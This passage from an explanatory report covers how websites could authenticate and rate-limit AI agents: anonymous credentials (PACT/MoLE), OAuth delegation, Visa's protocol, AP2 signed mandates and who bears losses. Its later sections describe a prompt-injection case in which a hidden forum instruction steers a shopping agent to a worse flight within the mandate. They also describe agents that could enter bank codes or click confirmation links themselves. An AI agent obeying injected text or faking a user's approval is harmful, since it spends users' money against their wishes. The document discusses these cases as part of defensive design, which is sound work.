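An operator could instead act as an Anchor for its own agents. Meta, for example, could give each Muse user a fixed number of Endorsements. A shop could then block a user who tests stolen cards without learning the user's name or blocking everyone else on the platform. Web Bot Auth doesn't provide a way to do this.

Moderators could accept these Endorsements alongside those for people, and a Credential would then not reveal that the visitor is an agent. Or they could keep a separate pool for agents, with different limits, but this would provide little anonymity at first. Meta and OpenAI send most of the agent traffic that sites can recognise, so a site would have a good chance of guessing which of them had vouched for a visitor.

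The operator would also decide how many Endorsements its users get. An operator that wants more customers has a reason to be generous, especially if sites can't easily trace the resulting abuse back to it. Cloudflare says that in ordinary Privacy Pass, a platform that hands out too many tokens risks its reputation, because an issuer can stop trusting it.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a version for bots in general. An Anchor might require a bot's operator to be a registered company or to pay $100. A site would learn which Anchor had vouched for the bot but not which bot it was. The site could limit each bot's requests, but it couldn't block one particular company's bot.

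They consider this an advantage because it prevents sites from discriminating against particular bots. But it also prevents sites from keeping a list of banned bots or auditing what a particular bot has done. Anonymous tokens would suit a small search engine that wants the same access as Google, but a shop that has to find out who placed a fraudulent order would be better off with a signature.

### The weakest Anchor sets the starting limit

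Suppose GateCo trusts a bank and a free email provider as Anchors. It might want to allow the bank's customers 500 requests on their first visit and people with only an email account ten. But GateCo can't see which Anchor is behind a new Credential, so it has to give everyone the same initial limit. Abusers will choose the email provider, so the safe limit is ten.

The cost to an abuser depends on the same choice. If a fake email account costs 5 cents and comes with two Endorsements, the 60 requests from the earlier example cost less than a tenth of a cent each, even if the list also includes a hundred careful Anchors.

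Mozilla's remedy is to give new visitors little access at first and more if they behave well. That should work for people who return often to sites with the same Moderator. It is less useful for an agent that visits a site once to compare 200 products. GateCo could also remove the email provider from its list, but then people without a bank account or a paid subscription would have to solve CAPTCHAs again.

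Rescorla and Barnes avoid the problem by letting the Moderator see the Anchor, so it can set a different limit for each Anchor. That reveals more about the visitor, which probably matters less for a company's crawler than for Maria.

### Finding a bad Anchor

An Anchor might sell Endorsements to abusers, or attackers might steal its key and make as many as they like. GateCo would see more abuse but couldn't tell which Anchor's Endorsements were behind it, because PACT deliberately hides that information. A bad certificate, by contrast, names the certificate authority that issued it, so browser makers know whom to blame.

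Mozilla suggests measuring each Anchor's abuse rate with Prio, a system for adding up private data. Suppose a browser is reporting that its Endorsement came from the VPN company. It represents this as a 1, splits the 1 into two random-looking numbers, such as 734 and −733, and sends one to each of two separate organisations. Each organisation adds up the numbers it receives from thousands of browsers. Neither total reveals anything by itself, but their sum is the number of visitors the VPN company endorsed. If GateCo gets such totals for abusive visitors and for all visitors, it can work out which Anchors have high abuse rates.

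This relies on the two organisations not sharing individual reports, and would also need some protection against abusers who name the wrong Anchor. Schlesinger and colleagues have not yet written the section of their draft on this feedback, so the method for removing bad Anchors is still mostly an idea. Until it works, Moderators have good reason to trust only large, familiar Anchors, which Mozilla acknowledges could create new gatekeepers.

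### Why large Moderators have an advantage

If ten shops each run their own Moderator and each allows 30 abusive requests, an abuser with an Endorsement for every shop can make 300, whereas with a shared Moderator a single Endorsement allows only 30 across all ten. A shared Moderator also has more behaviour to assess, so it can judge visitors sooner. Schlesinger and colleagues acknowledge that Moderators benefit from scale in this way.

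The same scale makes a mistake more serious for the visitor. Losing a Credential from a company that serves a fifth of the web, as Cloudflare does, would affect much of what a person does online, while losing one from a Moderator that covers ten shops is a nuisance.

Mozilla's main safeguard is to let each site pick its Moderator and each Moderator pick its Anchors, so newcomers don't need permission from a dominant company. This improves on ARC and ACT alone, because the organisation that vouches for a user no longer has to share a key with the one that enforces the limit. But Mozilla accepts that it can't reverse the existing pressure towards centralisation, and many sites will probably use whichever Moderator comes with their network provider.

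Browser makers would gain some power as well. Schlesinger and colleagues suggest that browsers might refuse to use an Anchor until enough people have its Endorsements, because a small group offers little anonymity. This would protect users but make it harder for a new Anchor to get started.

### Device attestation

A phone or laptop is much harder to fake in bulk than an email account, and hardware makers can use this to vouch for visitors. In device attestation, code the manufacturer builds into a device proves what software the device is running.

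Google proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have told sites what browser, operating system and device a visitor was using. Mozilla objects that sites could have admitted only approved browsers, which would have made it almost impossible to launch a new one. Google abandoned the proposal in 2023.

Apple's Private Access Tokens reveal far less because they use Privacy Pass, so a site learns only that a trusted issuer vouched for the visitor. *Private Access Tokens* (Hendrickson, Iyengar and colleagues, 2021) describes an early design, with contributors from Apple, Google, Fastly and Cloudflare. Mozilla credits Apple's system with showing that anonymous rate limits work, but objects that access would depend on owning expensive hardware that the manufacturer, not the user, controls. Users also lose their privacy if the party that checks the device and the party that issues the tokens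 work together to track them.

Attestation works poorly for cloud agents such as Muse, because they don't run on a device that the user owns. Even a person would have trouble with attestation on an old laptop with an unusual operating system.

Cloudflare's proposed test for any new system is whether people anywhere can build their own device and browser, use any operating system, and still access the web. If attestation by certain manufacturers becomes the only workable signal, Cloudflare writes, "we should stop". PACT's design passes this test, but a Moderator could still choose to trust only device makers. The technology blog rud.is (2026) predicts pressure to do so, because abusers will farm Endorsements from weak Anchors and hardware checks are the obvious response.

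### One harmful request is within the limit

Mozilla's case for PACT starts from the idea that bots do harm by operating beyond human scale. That is true of comment spam and of attacks that overload a server, but a hijacked agent can do harm with a single wrong purchase. If Maria's agent were hijacked, a fraudulent order might use only one of its 20 credits.

A Moderator could withhold a new Credential after one suspicious order, but Cloudflare warns that blocking someone based on a single request is risky. Issuing or withholding a Credential also doesn't undo the earlier order or cancel its payment.

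Evidence that arrives late is also hard to use. For example, a customer may dispute a card payment three weeks after the order. By then the agent has exchanged its Credential many times, and the Moderator can't tell which one it now holds, because the design prevents the Moderator from linking visits. The shop still has the delivery address and can close the customer's account, but PACT was supposed to reduce the need for ordinary records like these.

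Rescorla and Barnes note that credential stuffing, in which attackers try stolen passwords on many accounts, is harder to detect when clients are anonymous. A site can still look at IP addresses and failed logins, but it can't use the tokens to connect one attempt with the next.

### Status of the standards

In December 2025, Trouton (2025) put PACT on the agenda of an anti-fraud group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for browsers. The Next Web reported that the June announcement gave no date for deployment. At the end of July, Manic (2026) told site owners in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* that they couldn't use PACT yet.

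The proposed standard is now called Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements, or MoLE. Employees of Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare published the architecture on 6 July 2026 as an individual draft, which means that no IETF working group has adopted it. The draft expires on 7 January 2027 unless they update it. The IETF has created a mailing list to discuss the proposal, but not a working group.

*MoLE Protocols*, a companion draft by Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), describes two kinds of Endorsement and three kinds of Credential, and warns that some may disappear. One open question is how a Moderator's rules would translate into ACT's charges and refunds.

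The building blocks are at different stages of standardization. Privacy Pass is a finished standard, and its working group has adopted ARC, according to the IETF's *Privacy Pass (privacypass) Internet Drafts*. ACT was still an individual proposal in February 2026, when Schlesinger and Meunier published a version of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* that was due to expire on 17 August.

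## Proof that a user authorised the agent

Signed requests identify an agent's operator, and anonymous tokens limit how much a visitor can do, but neither shows what the user allowed. An airline that receives an agent's order for a $390 ticket may want evidence that a customer agreed to it. Two older systems handle permission between strangers. OAuth lets a person give software limited access to an account, and card networks let a shop charge a customer it has never met. Several groups are extending these systems to AI agents.

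### How OAuth grants limited access

Suppose Maria wants a travel app to read her online calendar. OAuth lets her allow this without giving the app her password, which it could also use to read her email or lock her out of the account.

1. The app sends Maria's browser to the calendar company's login page.
2. Maria logs in there, so the app never sees her password. The page lists what the app wants to do, such as read events, and she agrees.
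3. The calendar company gives the app an access token, a string that works only for those permissions and usually expires.
4. The app sends the token with each request, and the company checks it.

Maria can cancel the token later without changing her password.

OAuth needs a person only at step 2. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that OAuth assumes someone is there to consent and that the permission goes directly to one piece of software. An agent may need a new permission while its user is asleep, or pass part of the job to another agent. Developers who use OAuth unchanged tend to either let the agent reuse the user's token, which makes the agent indistinguishable from the user, or give it a long-lived key with broad access.

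One partial remedy is a vault that keeps the real credentials and gives the agent only a reference to them. A thief who copies the reference gets nothing usable. But a hijacked agent could presumably still send the vault requests to use the credentials.

Authorisation is harder to prove when agents delegate to other agents in a chain. According to *AI Identity*, no production-ready standard lets every service along a chain trace a permission back to the person who gave it. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes that an agent may never pass on more permission than it has. If Maria's agent may spend $400, it could authorise a specialist travel agent to spend $350 but not $450.

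### How card networks handle strangers

Before a shop can accept cards, a bank or payment company has to approve it. When Maria pays online, her own bank decides whether to allow the charge. Her bank may first ask her to approve the charge in an app or enter a code, through a system called 3-D Secure.

If the buyer later disputes the charge, her bank can take the money back through the card network, which is called a chargeback. The shop usually loses the money unless it can show that the charge was valid. The shop also generally bears the loss from online fraud, but the loss usually moves to the bank if the bank authenticated the buyer through 3-D Secure.

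Card payments therefore assume that a person is present at every purchase, while OAuth assumes this only at the start. The overview of AP2, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, describes the assumption behind card payments as a human clicking "buy" on a trusted website. An agent can fill in the card number, and if it can read Maria's messages, it may be able to enter the bank's code too. The bank's records would then show that Maria had approved the purchase.

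### Authenticated delegation

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends OAuth and the login standard built on it, OpenID Connect, so that a site could verify that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person permitted the action.

1. Maria proves who she is with an existing account, such as her email or work account, or with a stronger digital ID.
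2. She issues a credential that names her agent, lists its permissions and carries a signature linked to her identity.
3. The agent presents the credential to a travel site.
4. The site checks the signature and whether the requested action is within the permissions.

South and colleagues also discuss an agent that buys a flight. A user could paste a card number into the agent's instructions and tell it to stay within a budget, but the budget would then depend entirely on the model's reliability. They prefer that the booking service store the card securely and enforce a spending limit.

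A credential can also show the site what the agent can't do. In one of their examples, a doctor's agent can read only text. It uses the doctor's ordinary login to access a medical portal, which gives it a patient's full record, including a video assessment by a specialist. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone, and the doctor overlooks the agent's standard caveat. If the credential had stated the limitation, the portal could have prompted a person to review the video.

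Sites need permissions that ordinary code can check, but people describe what they want in everyday language. South and colleagues propose translating these descriptions into access rules that people can inspect. Maria would still have to read the rules, because if the translation is wrong, a valid signature could authorise something she didn't want.

### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help shops recognise approved shopping agents. Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce* that the protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both use Web Bot Auth to authenticate the agent.

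An approved agent sends the shop a signed request, and the shop checks it like any other Web Bot Auth signature. According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications*, additional signatures can cover information about the customer and the payment.

The agent can state that it intends to look at or buy a specific product, and whether the customer already has an account with the shop. It can also supply payment details, which Visa's *From bot to buyer* describes as tokenised credentials. These replace the real card number with a substitute.

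A hijacked agent can still declare a false intent. The main gain over a signature alone is that a card network has approved the agent. A shop that wants to know what Maria herself agreed to needs proof of her approval.

### Signed mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

AP2, which Google announced in September 2025, records the user's approval in signed documents called mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. A Payment Mandate covers how much it may pay and with which card, and goes to the companies that handle the payment.

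AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two modes. If the user is present, she approves the final order. If she isn't, she approves "open" mandates that contain conditions, and the agent later signs "closed" mandates for a particular order. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the second mode in detail.

1. The agent drafts open mandates from Maria's request.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in her banking app, shows her the conditions. She approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the app signs the mandates. They include the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them. Maria can now leave.
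3. The agent chooses a ticket, and the travel site signs the final order.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that order with its own key.
5. The company that holds Maria's card details checks the payment conditions and releases a payment token.
6. The travel site checks the order against Maria's conditions and starts the payment.
7. The site's payment processor checks the Payment Mandates. The processor and the site then return signed receipts.

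All these checks have to run in ordinary code, which an injected instruction can't persuade, and no language model may run the trusted surface.

Sometimes the signature comes from someone other than Maria. In one version, an issuer such as a bank vouches for the app that collects her approval. In the other, the agent's operator signs for her, and the site has to trust that the operator asked her. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires operators to keep that signing key where the agent can't access it, but a travel site can't easily check that they do.

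### FIDO's standards work and early use

On 28 April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind the passkeys that replace passwords, announced that it would develop standards for agents. Google contributed AP2, and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, which the two companies had developed together. The FIDO Alliance reported that the updated AP2 added support for purchases made while the user is absent.

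Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, says AP2 defines how the parties express and pass on a user's consent. Verifiable Intent turns that consent into evidence that a bank or card network can check without relying on the operator's private logs.

FIDO's members still have to review and develop both contributions. One working group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, covers how people delegate actions to agents. Another, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, covers payments.

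There is little evidence of use so far. The software vendor Lumar's tracking page, *AP2*, put adoption at "early pilots" in July 2026, with no upward trend. FIDO's announcement and AP2's overview give no transaction figures. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard that works with AP2, mandates apply only if both the shop and the agent's platform declare support, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*. Visa's initial specifications apply only to its own network. So most purchases by agents probably still go through without a mandate.

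### One flight for under $400

Suppose Maria asks her agent to buy one ticket from Boston to Denver for under $400 by Friday, 11 December. The agent finds three suitable flights on fly.example, and Maria approves these conditions:

```
Checkout Mandate
  Allowed merchant:   fly.example
  Items:              one of BOS-DEN-0815, BOS-DEN-1140, BOS-DEN-2250

Payment Mandate
  Amount:             at most 39999 cents (US dollars)
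  Allowed payee:      fly.example
  Payment date:       no later than 11 December, 23:59
  Reference:          hash of the Checkout Mandate
```

The table shows what happens if the agent tries to buy something else.

| Attempted purchase | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A listed ticket for $450 | Blocked | Over the limit |
| A listed ticket for $390 on Saturday | Blocked | Too late |
| A $390 ticket from another seller | Blocked | Seller not allowed |
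| A $390 gift card from fly.example | Blocked | Item not listed |
| Two $190 tickets in one order | Blocked | Only one item allowed |
| Two separate orders for a $390 ticket | Perhaps blocked | Depends on who checks for earlier orders |
| The 22:50 flight for $390 when the 8:15 costs $210 | Allowed | Meets every condition |

Separate orders are a weak point. AP2 forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate unless a receipt shows that the first order failed. The payment companies may reject duplicates, but the protocol doesn't require them to. If an attacker controlled the agent's signing key and nobody else checked for duplicates, Maria could pay $780.

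The list of tickets is also awkward because AP2's standard conditions identify items by number and have no field for a destination, departure time or refund policy, although developers can add new conditions. A good fare that appears on Thursday wouldn't be on Maria's list. If she left out the list, the agent could buy that fare, but it could also buy a gift card or a ticket to Miami. A site that finds the conditions too vague can refuse the order until Maria approves it herself.

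The documentation defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples sets it at 100.50. Two companies that read the unit differently would disagree about the maximum by a factor of 100.

### How a hijacked agent buys the wrong ticket

Suppose somebody who earns a commission on the 22:50 flight posts a hidden instruction on a travel forum. Maria's agent reads it and chooses that flight for $390. The order passes every check because the ticket is on the list and costs less than $400, and the flight arrives before the deadline. The mandate doesn't record that Maria would have preferred to save $180 and arrive before midnight.

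According to AP2's security analysis, prompt injection can lead an agent to choose badly, and the protocol relies on the conditions to limit the damage. This is an improvement on giving the agent a card number, which could expose Maria's whole credit limit. With a single-use mandate, she loses at most $390. But the limit applies to each user separately, and one post can hijack many agents.

The attack could also come before Maria signs. The agent drafts the conditions, so a hijacked agent could add a useless ticket to the list. She might notice it among three flights, but probably not among 60.

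### Limits at the site

In *Know Your Agent*, Tom Loosemore (2026) of the consultancy Public Digital proposes a second line of defence for these cases. He advises public services and businesses to verify a declared agent's signature, check that the user's permission covers the exact action, and then apply their own safeguards. These include spending caps, a fresh confirmation before anything unusual or irreversible, a receipt, and a way to undo the action.

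The site's own limits matter most when an agent doesn't declare itself. One of Loosemore's diagrams includes the rule "No signature, no entry", but this can apply only to a channel for declared agents, because an agent in Maria's browser may look exactly like Maria. Loosemore therefore recommends treating a login as evidence that someone controls the account, without assuming that a person performed the action.

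For Maria's ticket, the airline could send a message to her phone with the price, departure time and refund terms. She would probably notice the 22:50 departure. The message has to reach her through a channel the agent doesn't control, because an agent that sorts her email could click a confirmation link itself.

Asking every customer to confirm an order would defeat much of the purpose of an agent, and the airline would lose sales. Suppose the airline earns $10 on a ticket and 1% of customers give up when they have to confirm. Asking then costs an average of 10 cents per order. If attackers hijack one order in 10,000 and each hijacked order costs the airline $390, asking saves less than 4 cents per order, even if it stops every attack. If they hijack one in 1,000, it saves up to 39 cents. An airline that doesn't bear the loss has much less reason to ask.

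A receipt helps only if Maria reads it while she can still cancel. For tickets booked directly with an airline at least a week before departure, US rules have long required the airline either to hold the fare for 24 hours without payment or to allow free cancellation within 24 hours. These rules would cover many hijacked ticket purchases. A money transfer or the leak of a medical record is much harder to undo.

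Loosemore thinks early payment schemes show that signed permissions can work, but doesn't know whether the approach will suit benefits, health or housing. Checking permissions also can't stop authorised requests from overloading a service. In one Dutch municipality, objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform to file them.

### Who pays for the unwanted ticket

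Cloudflare argued in November 2026 that websites bear most of the cost when agents cause problems. Rijo reports that the company lists 14 problems, including disputed orders, misused passwords and agents reading articles without anyone seeing the advertisements, and finds that sites pay for nearly all of them. Counting problems doesn't show who loses the most money, and Cloudflare sells its services to the sites, but card rules support part of its argument.

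Suppose Maria's agent buys the ticket through her airline account without a mandate, and she tells her bank that she didn't order it. The airline can show only an ordinary login. Unless the bank authenticated her through 3-D Secure, the airline will probably lose the dispute, even if Maria just changed her mind.

With mandates, the airline can produce the conditions Maria approved and the signed receipts. If it had sold her a $450 ticket, these records would support her, because somebody accepted an order outside her limits. For the $390 ticket, they support the airline. AP2 specifies how to verify this evidence but leaves resolving disputes to others.

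US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50. But a charge counts as unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder received no benefit. Maria authorised her agent to buy a ticket. It isn't clear whether an attacker's instruction cancels that authority, and her signed conditions would make it harder to argue that it does.

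Mandates could therefore move some losses from shops to users. That seems fair if Maria regrets a purchase she approved, but less so if an attacker hijacked her agent. The operator chooses the model and its defences, so it is usually better placed than Maria or the airline to prevent a hijacking. Yet the operator may not be a party to the card payment. Card networks could require operators to cover such losses as a condition of approval, which would give operators a strong reason to improve their defences.

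Cloudflare's answer is a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition, which will take proposals to standards bodies including the IETF. The coalition starts from Cloudflare's "Intermediation Principle", that users and sites should keep the same relationship and security duties when an agent stands between them. A site should be able to recognise Maria and hold her accountable as if she had visited directly, and the operator should be accountable too. Rijo reports that Cloudflare had not named the coalition's members as of early November, so its level of support is hard to judge.

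The principle works well when a user abuses a site through an agent. When an agent is hijacked, the principle needs a rule that divides responsibility between the user and the operator. Treating the purchase as though Maria had made it herself would make her pay for it.

### What the proof reveals about the user

A permission that a site can trace to a person also creates a record of what that person does. The proposal by South and colleagues cryptographically links every authorisation to the digital identity of whoever granted it. PACT's designers take nearly the opposite approach and try to stop sites from linking visits. In VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, a Visa executive lists the underlying consumer's identity among the information that agents pass to merchants.

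AP2 reduces the exposure by dividing the information between the shop, which receives the order, and the payment companies, which receive the amount and the card. Mandates can also contain hashes in place of the permitted items and sellers, and the agent reveals only the entries that apply to the purchase. When Maria's agent buys the 22:50 ticket, fly.example doesn't learn which other flights she would have accepted. The app can add dummy hashes to hide how many there were.

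The payment companies still have to see Maria's $399.99 limit to enforce it. An airline that processes its own payments would see it too. By then it has already set the price of this ticket, but it could record that she was willing to pay more. AP2 also allows companies to share mandates under separate agreements, and the two halves of the record can be joined during a dispute.

Requiring proof of delegation for purchases may reduce users' privacy only modestly, since sellers such as airlines already need the customer's name. Users would lose much more privacy if sites demanded the proof before showing a page. Few agent requests reach a checkout, so a site could ask for the proof there and let agents browse without it.

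### Card networks as gatekeepers

Approval by a card network may also determine which agents can visit a site. PPC Land's *Cloudflare partners with Visa and Mastercard to secure AI agent shopping* describes an optional Cloudflare rule that would let agents registered with Visa or Mastercard past a site's other bot protection. Shops that admit Meta's agent could block a small operator's unregistered agent, even if it was only comparing prices.

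The card networks share some of the strengths that browser makers have in policing certificate authorities. Visa says more than 175 million merchant locations accept its cards, so losing its approval could be very costly for a shopping agent. Disputes also give the networks evidence of harm that Cloudflare can't get from watching request rates. They could suspend an operator whose agents cause too many chargebacks, much as they already act against merchants.

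But the same companies would then approve the agents, set the dispute rules and help decide what counts as proof of consent. Google says it donated AP2 to FIDO to keep the protocol independent of any one platform, and AP2 can support other payment methods. These safeguards help prevent control by Google but do less to limit Visa and Mastercard, whose representatives chair the payments group. None of the chairs or vice-chairs that FIDO named in April came from a consumer organisation.
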